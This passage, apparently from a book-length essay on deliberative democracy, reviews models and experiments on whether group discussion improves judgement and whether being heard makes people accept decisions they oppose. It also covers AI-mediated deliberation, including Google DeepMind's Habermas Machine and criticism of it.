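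The philosopher Daniel Singer replied to Thompson's point about randomness in 2019. He argued that picking people at random is just how Hong and Page obtained diverse groups, and that the groups' diversity still explains why they do well. This seems right, since a random group that happened to consist of three Anns would have no advantage. But the values on Hong and Page's circle have no pattern, so there is little for an expert to learn. Singer also worked with Patrick Grim and others on simulations in which neighbouring points had similar values, as they do when a problem has a pattern people can learn, and in these the best solvers could beat the random ones.

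A defender of Landemore can reasonably use the theorem to illustrate how experts who think alike get stuck, and why someone with a different background might help. However, this supports adding some different people, not necessarily everyone. A panel chosen for both ability and variety would do just as well, unless nobody can tell in advance which kinds of thinking will matter. Landemore believes this is usually true in politics, but the theorem cannot support that claim.

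The first condition is the hardest to meet in a political debate. Residents who disagree about the bridge often disagree about which outcome is better, not only about how to reach it. A resident who cares most about the farms and one who cares most about the cost will not both see the same plan as an improvement.

### What the models establish about real debates

In mathematical models, discussion can make a crowd wiser by pooling what its members know, but it can also make the crowd less wise by making people's errors more alike. Which effect is larger depends on how much people know beforehand, how much of that knowledge reaches everyone and who has a reason to speak.

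None of the models provides evidence about how real groups score on these points. They also all assume there is a correct answer, so they do not apply to choices like the one between the park and the library.

These models also leave out much of what defenders of debate value, such as weeding out bad arguments. Bauer and Haret's jurors can add evidence but never discard it. A more general version of Dietrich and Spiekermann's model allows irrelevant things, such as a defendant's skin colour, to influence people, but their main simulations leave this out. Hong and Page's solvers, by contrast, discard every worse solution instantly. Real groups sometimes catch a bad argument and sometimes adopt it, and only experiments can show how often they do each.

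The models are more useful as advice on running a meeting. A few widely repeated points can crowd out the rest, so it makes sense to collect people's views and evidence before anyone speaks. The chair should ask the winning side for its reasons too, and not treat sudden unanimity as proof that the group has heard everything.

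## What experiments show about discussion and better judgement

Mathematical models can show that discussion might help a group or harm it, but experiments are needed to find out which happens with real people. Questions with a checkable answer are the easiest to study, because researchers can count how many people get them right alone and how many do so together. For policy questions, researchers have to use less direct measures, such as how much people know afterwards, which way their opinions move, and how well their reasons fit their conclusions.

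### Puzzles with a right answer

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that people usually fail when they try it alone. Four cards lie on a table, showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Most people choose only E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

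In a 1998 study, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, to 143 American undergraduates. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% solved it. The rest worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups solved it. If only 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, about four groups in ten would include someone who could, so several groups probably worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start.

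In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier ran four experiments to test whether groups just follow their most confident member, who is often right. One used the following problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it is impossible to tell, but the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her.

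The researchers gave this problem to 215 people online, then showed each of them one argument against their answer, written by another participant. Of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one, and 62 of those could explain why it was right. None of the 19 who had solved the problem changed their answer. The arguments gave no sign of how confident their writers were. Confident readers were no harder to persuade, although over a third of those who were wrong had chosen the top of the confidence scale. In a further test, the researchers reworded the problem so that "cannot be determined" became correct, and showed people the same arguments. Only one person in 26 was persuaded by the argument that had worked before.

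The researchers then had 98 Swiss students discuss the problem face to face in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% before the discussion to 63% after it. In all 11 groups where at least one member had solved the problem, the group adopted that answer. In five of them, a single student persuaded colleagues who all agreed on the same wrong answer. The researchers left out another group, which had rejected a member's correct answer, arguing that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried. Working alone afterwards, 39% of the students solved two new problems of the same kind, so some had learned the method as well as the answer.

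Trouche and colleagues gave three problems to 151 ten-year-olds, and confidence mattered more in one than in the other two. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many people say €10. On the other two problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer. On the stamp problem only 8 of 13 did, and groups often adopted a confident child's wrong answer. The researchers suggest that children could show how they had reached €20 but could not explain what was wrong with €10.

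Discussion can also worsen people's judgement. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier study by Iris Levin and Sara Druyan in which groups of schoolchildren did worse on a physics problem after talking about it. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, which 13-year-olds had probably never encountered, and there were sensible arguments for the wrong answer. So the right answer tends to win when the listeners know enough to recognise it and whoever has it can demonstrate it. Jurors examining a switchblade may meet both conditions, but voters comparing two economic policies seldom do.

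### Estimates and the wisdom of crowds

Many practical questions call for an estimate that nobody can prove correct on the spot. The average of many independent guesses is often more accurate than nearly all the individual guesses, and some psychologists conclude from this that people should not influence one another. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested this conclusion on the audience of a public event in Buenos Aires.

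The 5,180 participants each wrote down estimates of eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they answered all eight again alone. The average of just four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. On the questions that nobody had discussed, second guesses improved the crowd's average by less than 3%, so the gain did not come from having another try.

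The groups also did better than any of seven simple rules for combining their members' first guesses, such as taking the middle one or following the most confident person. When 100 students repeated the experiment in a laboratory, they rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" highest among the descriptions of their discussions. This is only their own account, but it is consistent with the groups doing better than the simple rules.

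There are two reasons for caution. First, only 280 of the roughly 946 groups handed in complete papers, though Navajas and colleagues got the same result in the laboratory. Second, the benefit appeared only when the researchers combined several groups. One group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five people's separate guesses, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so the groups' errors tended to cancel out. This fits the jury theorem's point about independence. A town estimating next year's traffic over its bridge would do well to hold several small, separate meetings and average the results.

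Joshua Becker and colleagues (2019) asked Americans factual questions that divide people by party, then let them revise their answers after seeing the estimates of others in their own party. The answers became more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a finding by Baccini and colleagues (2023) that the effect depends on how strong the bias is. If so, exchanging estimates may do little for a strongly partisan crowd.

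 If so, exchanging estimates may do little for a strongly partisan crowd.

### How a deliberative poll works

Most political debates include questions that no one can settle by measuring something. To study these, the political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which is meant to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. It has five steps:

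1. Researchers prepare briefing papers with arguments for and against each proposal, and advisers with opposing views check them for balance.
2. They recruit a random sample of the public and survey their opinions before anyone in the sample has seen the papers.
3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and discuss the proposals in small groups that the organisers have made up at random. Trained moderators bring out arguments on both sides and keep their own views to themselves.
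4. Each group agrees on questions, and panels of experts who disagree with one another answer them.
5. Participants fill in the same questionnaire again in confidence. They never vote as a group or try to reach a common position.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without taking part. If opinions change only among the participants, the cause is probably the event rather than something in the news, which would probably have affected both groups.

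### America in One Room

The best-known recent example took place in Dallas in September 2019, where 526 registered voters from across the United States discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13 (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). A control group of 844 people did not attend. Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

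On 26 of the proposals, the parties began at opposite ends. At least 15% of each party's members had chosen the most extreme answer on their side, and most of their fellow members with an opinion leaned the same way. The table gives average ratings for five of these proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
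| Keep protecting immigrants who came illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9 → 9.06 | 3.7 → 4.54 | 5.21 → 4.52 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.21 | 7.0 → 6.47 | 3.07 → 3.26 |

The control group's opinions hardly changed, but among participants the gap between the parties narrowed significantly on 20 of the 26 proposals (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). Stanford News (2021) reported an earlier count of 19. Participants also came to dislike the other party much less.

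The gap between Democrats and Republicans can narrow without both sides moving towards the middle. On refugees, Democrats became more strongly opposed to the proposal, but the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further in the same direction. On average, participants moved to the left on four of the five subjects and to the right on the economy.

It is harder to say whether their judgement improved. Fishkin and colleagues argue that partisans arrive with opinions based on one side's arguments and adjust them after considering the other side's. That is plausible, and someone who has heard both sides can judge better. But two parties can also move closer together by moving away from the truth, and nobody can check most of these proposals against a right answer. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics might also be unusually open-minded. At the start, though, the researchers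 found almost no difference between participants and the control group in attitudes to people who disagreed with them, and no significant difference on five of seven general political knowledge questions.

Ten months later, the participants' opinions had moved much of the way back, and the remaining change disappeared in a comparison with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that such a poll is meant to advise governments, which need to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defence of using the poll as advice, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hoped that a weekend's discussion would leave people with better opinions. The participants had, however, gone home to a bitter presidential campaign, which may have contributed to the reversal.

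In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The participants were also following the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. Fishkin and colleagues call this a civic awakening and argue that it explains the difference in votes. They assume that they have not missed some other influence on both engagement and voting. Even if they are right, people can become more engaged without judging better. It is also odd that the two groups voted so differently when their opinions on policy were again so similar.

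### Why like-minded groups in Colorado became more extreme

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie got a very different result in 2005. They brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, screening out anyone whose politics did not fit their city. They formed ten groups, each from a single city. The groups discussed an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on a position. Members gave their opinions privately before and after the discussion.

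The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart than they began. Members of each group also became more alike in their views.

Sunstein calls this the law of group polarization and gives two explanations for it. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments people hear favour that side, so members find new reasons for what they already think. People also compare themselves with the rest of the group and shift to keep up with it. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts much the same. Members of the Colorado groups shifted even in their private answers, so they cannot all have been pretending to agree.

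The two events differed in almost every way that might matter.

| | Colorado | America in One Room |
|---|---|---|
| Members of each group | People from one city with similar politics | A random mixture of voters |
| Information | What the members already knew | Balanced briefing papers and experts who disagreed |
| Moderator | None | Trained to bring out both sides |
| Group decision | Members tried to agree | None |
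| Length | One meeting | A long weekend |

The mixture of people probably explains much of the contrast, but a Finnish experiment by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) suggests that it does not explain all of it. They assigned people to like-minded or mixed groups to discuss immigration, with background information and moderators. People who began with negative views of immigration became more favourable to it even in groups where everyone had started with those views. Information and moderation may therefore have some of the same effect as hearing from opponents. The lack of a group decision might also help, because members who do not have to agree have less reason to conform.

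Neither becoming more extreme nor moving closer together is enough to show whether a group's judgement has improved. A group that began with a mild dislike of slavery and came to demand its abolition would have polarised in the right direction. The Colorado groups from the two cities moved away from each other on the same questions. If those questions had right answers, the groups in at least one city must have moved the wrong way, and nothing in the discussion gave them a means of finding out which.

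### Whether the benefit comes from talking

People at a deliberative poll read, listen to experts and think, as well as talk. If reading and thinking produce the benefit, a government could send everyone a good pamphlet instead of holding a meeting.

In 2003, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer examined a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Australian rainforest. They surveyed the jurors at the start, after they had gathered information, and again after they had formally discussed it. Most of the change in the jurors' attitudes came before the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer call this earlier process "deliberation within", in which people weigh reasons in their own heads and imagine other people's points of view.

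The study has limits. The jury was small, and the stages always came in the same order, so the first had the best chance of changing minds whatever it contained. That stage also offered much more than reading, since jurors could question experts and chat to one another.

Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) ran a better test by building a randomised experiment into a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut. About 130 residents discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether neighbouring towns should share tax revenue. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss the airport first and half to discuss revenue sharing first, and surveyed everyone after the first discussion. By then everyone had received the same briefing papers and knew that both discussions were planned, but each half had discussed only one issue, so any difference between the halves must have come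 from the discussions.

The discussions had a substantial effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, but only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, which residents had argued about for years. So talking can add something to reading, especially when people do not already have firm opinions. However, residents also listened to experts in the sessions, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of listening to experts and talking with other residents.

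The puzzle experiments suggest the same. Fewer than half the people who read a single argument for the right answer to the problem about Linda changed their minds, whereas in the Swiss groups one correct member was enough to convince the whole group. Trouche and colleagues suggest this is because people in a discussion, unlike a pamphlet, can rephrase an argument and answer objections to it.

### Whether good discussions have good results

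Researchers who want to know whether better discussions lead to better results need a measure of each. The Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003, measures the discussion. It is based on Habermas's account of fair discourse. As Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, explains, it has five parts:

- **Participation:** whether people can speak freely.
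- **Level of justification:** whether they give reasons, and how complete those reasons are.
- **Content of justification:** whether they appeal to the common good or to the interests of one group.
- **Respect:** how they treat other people and their arguments.
- **Constructive politics:** whether they look for compromises or just repeat their positions.

Trained readers score each speech in a transcript. The scores do not depend on whether the claims are true, so a courteous and well-organised argument for a false conclusion can score highly.

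An experiment in Geneva suggests that the best way to run a discussion depends on the results people want. Lucio Baccaro, André Bächtiger and Marion Deville (2016) tried several formats for discussing political rights for foreigners. Opinions changed most in groups whose members did not have to take a position at the start, but the quality of those discussions was poor, members learned nothing measurable, and much of the change came from following the group. Members who had to take a position at the start changed their opinions least, but they learned more and argued better. A large change of opinion therefore may not show that a discussion went well.

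The Deliberative Reason Index measures a result of the discussion. It turns the test that Niemeyer and Dryzek applied to the Bloomfield jury into a single number. As on that jury, participants rate statements about the issue and rank the policies before and after the discussion. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings match, *r*, and how closely their rankings match, *q*. Both are correlations, which run from −1 for complete opposites to 1 for a perfect match. If there are *N* pairs, the index is:

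$$\text{DRI}=1-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}|r-q|$$

It is 1 minus twice the average difference between the two correlations. Suppose three residents are discussing the future of a bridge.

| Pair | Match in their views, *r* | Match in the policies they want, *q* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ann and Carol | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bob and Carol | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

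The average difference is 0.2, so the index is 0.6. Ann and Carol want quite different things, but they also see the issue differently, so this lowers the index only a little. For comparison, Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses twelve citizens' assemblies with 407 participants, where the index rose by about 0.1 on average.

This is a good measure of whether people's conclusions follow from their reasons, but it does not measure whether the reasons are good. People who all believed the same false report and all wanted the same policy because of it would score a perfect 1, even if they never spoke to one another.

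A study of language models from August 2026 shows why the quality of a discussion and its result should be measured separately. Flechtner analysed 1,980 runs in which five AI models answered questions about an issue that a citizens' assembly had considered. In two thirds of the runs, the models also discussed the issue. Their discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, almost the same as the 2.98 for people at a European deliberative poll. But even when the instructions explained how to deliberate well, the Deliberative Reason Index rose by only 0.03, less than a third of the gain in the human assemblies. The models' opinions were only about a third as varied as people's before the discussion, so they had few disagreements to work through. Newer models may do better, but a polite committee of people who already agree could also score well on discussion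 without reasoning much better afterwards.

### Evidence from parliaments

Experiments last a few days at most, whereas parliaments have left records of decades of debate. In *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy*, Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (April 2026) analysed 15 million speech segments from 1946 to 2025. The speeches came from the United States, Italy, Iceland, Poland, Turkey and Germany, with West Germany counted separately.

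The researchers used language models and other software to score how much each segment relied on the language of evidence, such as facts and reasoning, rather than intuition, such as beliefs and feelings. They compared each country's average score for each year with an index of deliberative democracy, which draws on experts' ratings of, for example, whether politicians justify their positions and respect counterarguments. The two were positively correlated in every country, from 0.36 in West Germany to 0.59 in Turkey. Years with more evidence-based language also tended to have clearer laws and more predictable enforcement, even after the researchers controlled for national income, judicial independence and other factors.

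These correlations do not show that better debate produces better government. More evidence-based language in one year predicted a higher democracy rating in the next, but a higher rating also predicted more evidence-based language. Aroyehun and colleagues accept that the influence may run both ways. A third factor could also drive both, as when a government in Poland or Turkey weakens the courts and the press and its supporters in parliament stop arguing from facts.

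The measures also overlap, because experts who rate how well a country's politicians justify their positions are partly judging the same speeches that the software scored. The software detects how speakers talk, not whether they are right. It can give a high score to a minister who quotes false statistics in the language of evidence, and a low one to a member who tells the house something true and new about what it is like to live on the minimum wage.

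## Whether being heard makes people accept decisions they oppose

Governments that want people to accept an unpopular decision are often advised to consult them first. The argument that people are owed a hearing does not depend on whether this works, but many defenders of debate also expect people to take a loss better when they have been heard. When people accept a result they did not want as legitimate, political scientists call it losers' consent.

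### Speaking after the decision

In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared ways of running a trial. In one experiment, students played a business game and then went through a hearing on a charge of spying on a rival company. Whether they won or lost, they thought the hearing was fairer when each side presented its own evidence than when an official investigated for both. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people want control over what the judge hears because they expect it to bring a better result.

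Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested that explanation in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They asked undergraduates to draw up class timetables, and an experimenter set a target for how many to finish. The students had different chances to comment on the target:

- Some gave their opinion before the experimenter fixed it.
- Some gave their opinion only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything.
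- The rest had no chance to comment.

Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards thought it less fair, but still fairer than those who never spoke.

Students who spoke before the target was set may have liked the procedure only because speaking gave them a chance of an easier target. Those who spoke afterwards had no such chance, so if people valued speaking only for its influence, these students should have liked the procedure no more than those who said nothing. The students' sense of control over the target explained only part of the effect of speaking.

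This is good evidence that people care about having a say apart from what it gets them, though it concerns a small matter in a laboratory. The sceptic who attributes the wish for a hearing to habit could also say that the students reacted as they would outside, where speaking usually does some good. Other researchers have not always found the same thing. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment*, a survey of 157 production workers about their employer's budgeting, supports the idea that workers value a say for the control it brings, but does not confirm that they value it for its own sake.

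In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought a procedure was, but actually speaking did not. That fits the idea that officials show respect by asking. It also means that officials may get credit for asking even if they don't listen.

### Losing under a fair procedure

People may think a procedure is fair without accepting its decision. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, measured both in 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high-school students. They varied how a decision was made and compared people who got the result they wanted with people who did not.

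In 18 of the experiments, participants imagined a decision that would affect them, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools. They said which result they preferred, then learned the decision and whether citizens, politicians or expert administrators had made it. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to spend on a party or give to the charity Doctors Without Borders. The classes discussed the choice, usually for about 20 minutes, and the researchers then settled it by a randomly chosen procedure.

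Getting the preferred result affected people's willingness to accept a decision about twice as much as the procedure did. This was true even for the difference between a direct vote and a decision by somebody else, which the researchers thought was probably the most effective procedural change a government could make. It rarely made any difference whether experts or elected politicians decided.

Earlier researchers had found that people are more willing to accept a decision when they think the procedure was fair, and Esaiasson and colleagues found the same in all 27 experiments. But a government controls only the procedure, which has to change how fair people think it is before that opinion can affect their willingness to accept the decision. Suppose a referendum raises people's fairness rating by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a full point of fairness raises acceptance by 0.5. The referendum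 then raises acceptance by only 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. Losing lowers acceptance directly and also makes the procedure seem less fair. In 25 of the 27 experiments, people thought a procedure fairer when it gave them the result they wanted.

Another experiment, with 1,001 Swedish adults, concerned a local ban on begging, which was a current political issue. People accepted the decision about as readily whether a council or a referendum made it, and much more readily if they agreed with it. Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, found a similar result in two survey experiments on the general population.

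However, these studies are mainly about who decides, and less about hearings. Only two of the 27 Swedish experiments varied whether a class could discuss the money before the decision. Discussion made the procedure seem fairer when an expert would decide, but made no clear difference when the class would vote. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that people who already have a vote gain little from another chance to take part. If so, a hearing matters most to people with no other say, like the farmer before the council.

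Governments cannot give everyone the result they want, but they can give everyone a fair procedure, and an effect half as large as that of winning is still worth having. Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in the authorities over time, even if they do little to make people accept any one decision.

### People who were not in the room

Most people affected by a public decision never attend a meeting about it. Citizens' juries and deliberative polls are kinds of mini-public, a small group that studies and discusses a public question and is usually chosen by lot to resemble the population. If being heard benefited only the members, a mini-public could do little for losers' consent in a country of millions.

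In *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts* (2020), James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that the wider public in Northern Ireland thought better of a mini-public there when they saw its members as people like themselves. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere asked Belgians to react to different ways of making a decision. Respondents supported the political system more when a government consulted a mini-public and adopted all its recommendations than when politicians decided in the usual way. They supported the system less when the government ignored the recommendations than when it did not consult a mini-public at all.

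So people outside the room do care about the process, but they seem to judge it by whether it leads to anything. That is sensible, since they cannot value a chance to speak that they never had. But if each person affected is owed a hearing, the farmer is still owed one even after someone like the farmer has been heard.

### An experiment in which everybody lost

AI systems can collect and summarise the opinions of far more people than a moderator can, so some researchers hope to use them to give more people a hearing. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a system could also increase losers' consent. The study recruited 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers. The system always announced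 the opposite of the outcome the participant wanted.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first spoke with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. The second saw a chart of other participants, arranged by how much the AI predicted they would support the proposal, and had to open three profiles from across the range, where they could hear people describe their own experiences. The third group did both, and the fourth did neither. The table shows the effects of the interview alone and the chart alone, in standard deviations.

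| | Hearing about other people | Giving an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision was reached | +0.77 | No clear effect |
| Trust | +0.71 | No clear effect |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | +0.34 | No clear effect |
| Feeling heard | +0.29 | +0.51 |

(The +0.34 and +0.29 fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

Giving an interview made people feel heard, but it did not clearly make them trust the process or accept its decision. Seeing a chart of why other people disagreed with them did more. The chart raised trust by 0.71 among people who had not given an interview, but by only 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and reacted worse when the decision went against them. One participant they spoke to afterwards said of a vote that went the way they wanted, "they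 must have listened", and would not have felt heard if it had failed.

Because nobody in the experiment got the result they wanted, it cannot show how these effects compare with the effect of winning. The participants were also paid strangers with nothing at stake.

The researchers also fixed each decision in advance and selected the profiles so that average support would match it. This is a legitimate way to make sure that everyone loses, but it means that the chart increased people's trust in a process that did not deserve it. One interviewee who had not seen the chart correctly suspected that the vote was "rigged".

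### Perceived and actual legitimacy

All these studies measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's *belief* that a decision is legitimate. Perceived and actual legitimacy can differ in either direction.

A sham hearing can satisfy people. Esaiasson and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholar Robert MacCoun that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". A hearing can also be a sham without anyone intending it. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (Janssens and Van De Putte, 2026) uses the example of Madrid's online platform, where residents made 27,309 proposals between 2015 and 2019. Nobody can read that many, and search engine users mostly look no further than the first page of results, so the order of the list probably decides which proposals get any attention. Many residents who made proposals may therefore not have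 been heard.

People can also be furious about a decision reached through a fair hearing. If the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* had listened to Tom Robinson and acquitted him, much of the town would have been outraged at a legitimate verdict.

Losers' consent is a side issue for someone who values debate as a way to find the truth. It can help a government carry out a good decision, but if the decision is bad, it would be better for the losers to stay angry and keep looking for the mistake. Speaking after a decision cannot improve that decision, though it may improve the next one.

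The experiment by Lind and colleagues gives more support to people who think that everyone affected by a decision is owed a hearing, because it suggests that people want to be heard for more than the influence it gives them. But it does not show that officials can meet this obligation by letting people talk after the decision is made. A hearing shows respect only if the official listens in order to decide. The experimenter had decided before some of the students spoke, so those students did not get a proper hearing.

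The Swedish results are more awkward for theorists who base legitimacy on public justification. Habermas and Cohen ask what free and equal citizens could accept for good reasons, so a survey of disappointed people cannot refute them. Still, Lafont thinks that losing a fair vote gives the minority a reason to accept the result for now, and people appear to give this reason little weight. She can reply that they ought to give it more, but a government that depends on their cooperation has to plan for how they actually respond.

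Estlund gives a similar answer, since his theory requires a procedure that reasonable citizens could accept, whatever actual citizens feel about its latest result. But resentment can be evidence that people are not being heard. When one group keeps losing and says that nobody listens, officials should check whether it is right before they blame the complaint on disappointment.

### The Habermas Machine

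In an ordinary meeting, people argue and, if all goes well, end up with something they can agree on. AI mediation can supply the agreed text without the argument, so it offers a way to ask what the argument was for. The best-known example is already history by the standards of AI. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it at Google DeepMind from Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and called it the Habermas Machine. It worked as follows:

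1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The members ranked the most successful drafts, and each privately wrote a criticism of the winner.
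4. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts. The members ranked these too, and then chose between the best statement from each round.

This took about 15 minutes a question, and the members never spoke to one another.

To compare the system with people, the researchers asked one person in each of 75 groups to mediate, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were not professionals, and they did not get a round of criticism. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

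The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a group, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

To test whether simply learning what the others thought had brought people closer, Tessler and colleagues had 372 people in 75 further groups read and rate one another's opinions without a mediator. Agreement did not change, and they conclude that the mediation made the difference. That seems right, but these people did not have a conversation either, so they could not ask what somebody meant or reply to an objection. The experiment shows that a well-written compromise brings people closer than silent reading does, but it did not compare either with talking.

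The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the British population. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not move. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the system could not check facts. The researchers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. The system was designed to find a statement that people would endorse, so someone who values debate as a way to reach the truth has little reason to be impressed.

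### What people lose by not answering one another

According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), Habermas told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in April 2025 that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used for publicity. Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name in future.

Tessler and colleagues took from Habermas the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández argues that this misreads Habermas, who requires people to be open to agreement when they argue but not to reach it. He adds that participants who only write to a machine never have to defend an opinion to anyone, which rules out deliberation from the start. *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (Volpe, 2025) also questions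 the nature of the agreement that Tessler and colleagues' system produces.

Suppose the town uses such a system to discuss its bridge, and everyone endorses the statement "The council should keep residents safe while protecting access to the farms." The farmer has read a sentence that mentions her concern, but nobody has had to tell her why the cost of repairs should outweigh it, and she has not had to answer the engineer. They may also have different policies in mind. An argument would probably have exposed the difference, because somebody would have asked what "protecting access" meant.

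The town therefore loses a way to test its reasons. In the Swiss puzzle groups, a student with the right answer could explain it again when the others objected, but the town's residents send their objections to the machine. If Lafont is right that a majority has to try to convince the people it outvotes, the town's decision is also less legitimate. The extra weight that the system gives to a minority's words does not help much, because no one in the majority has replied to them.

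Tessler and colleagues' system may also reduce goodwill between participants. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the ethics of technology, points out in *Computation and Deliberation* that they did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another more. He thinks the most important democratic work happens in the friction that the system removes.

On the other hand, some of that friction is people interrupting each other, and outnumbered women spoke less than men in the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues. Everyone who used the Habermas Machine had the same time to write, and nobody could interrupt them. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), says people may also be franker when nobody else in the group can judge them. It reports that participants felt they had affected the result most of the time and almost never felt pressed to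 adopt a view. It also notes that people who never meet may not develop trust and empathy, and leaves open whether they need these to accept a decision in the long run.

People who have not tried AI-mediated discussion are warier of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it and expected lower quality. So even if AI mediation produces a better statement, it may do less to make the outcome seem legitimate to people who did not take part.

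Palomo Hernández goes too far if he means that the system is useless unless everyone agrees. Tessler and colleagues say that a statement can describe a range of opinions, and people could rate it as low as they liked. A list of what a group agrees on and what still divides it would be a good way to *start* a meeting. The follow-up essay recommends something similar, treating the system's statements as proposals for people to criticise, change or reject.

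*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because AI mediators still need people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This would save people a lot of time and might lead to sensible decisions. But if a farmer's AI representative put her case to the council's representative, and nobody on the council read it, it would be hard to say that anyone had heard her.

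## Whether every point of view deserves equal weight

People who ask for every opinion to get equal weight can mean quite different things, and an argument for one meaning may not support another. Even if everyone affected by a decision should get a hearing, it may not follow that every opinion deserves equal weight.

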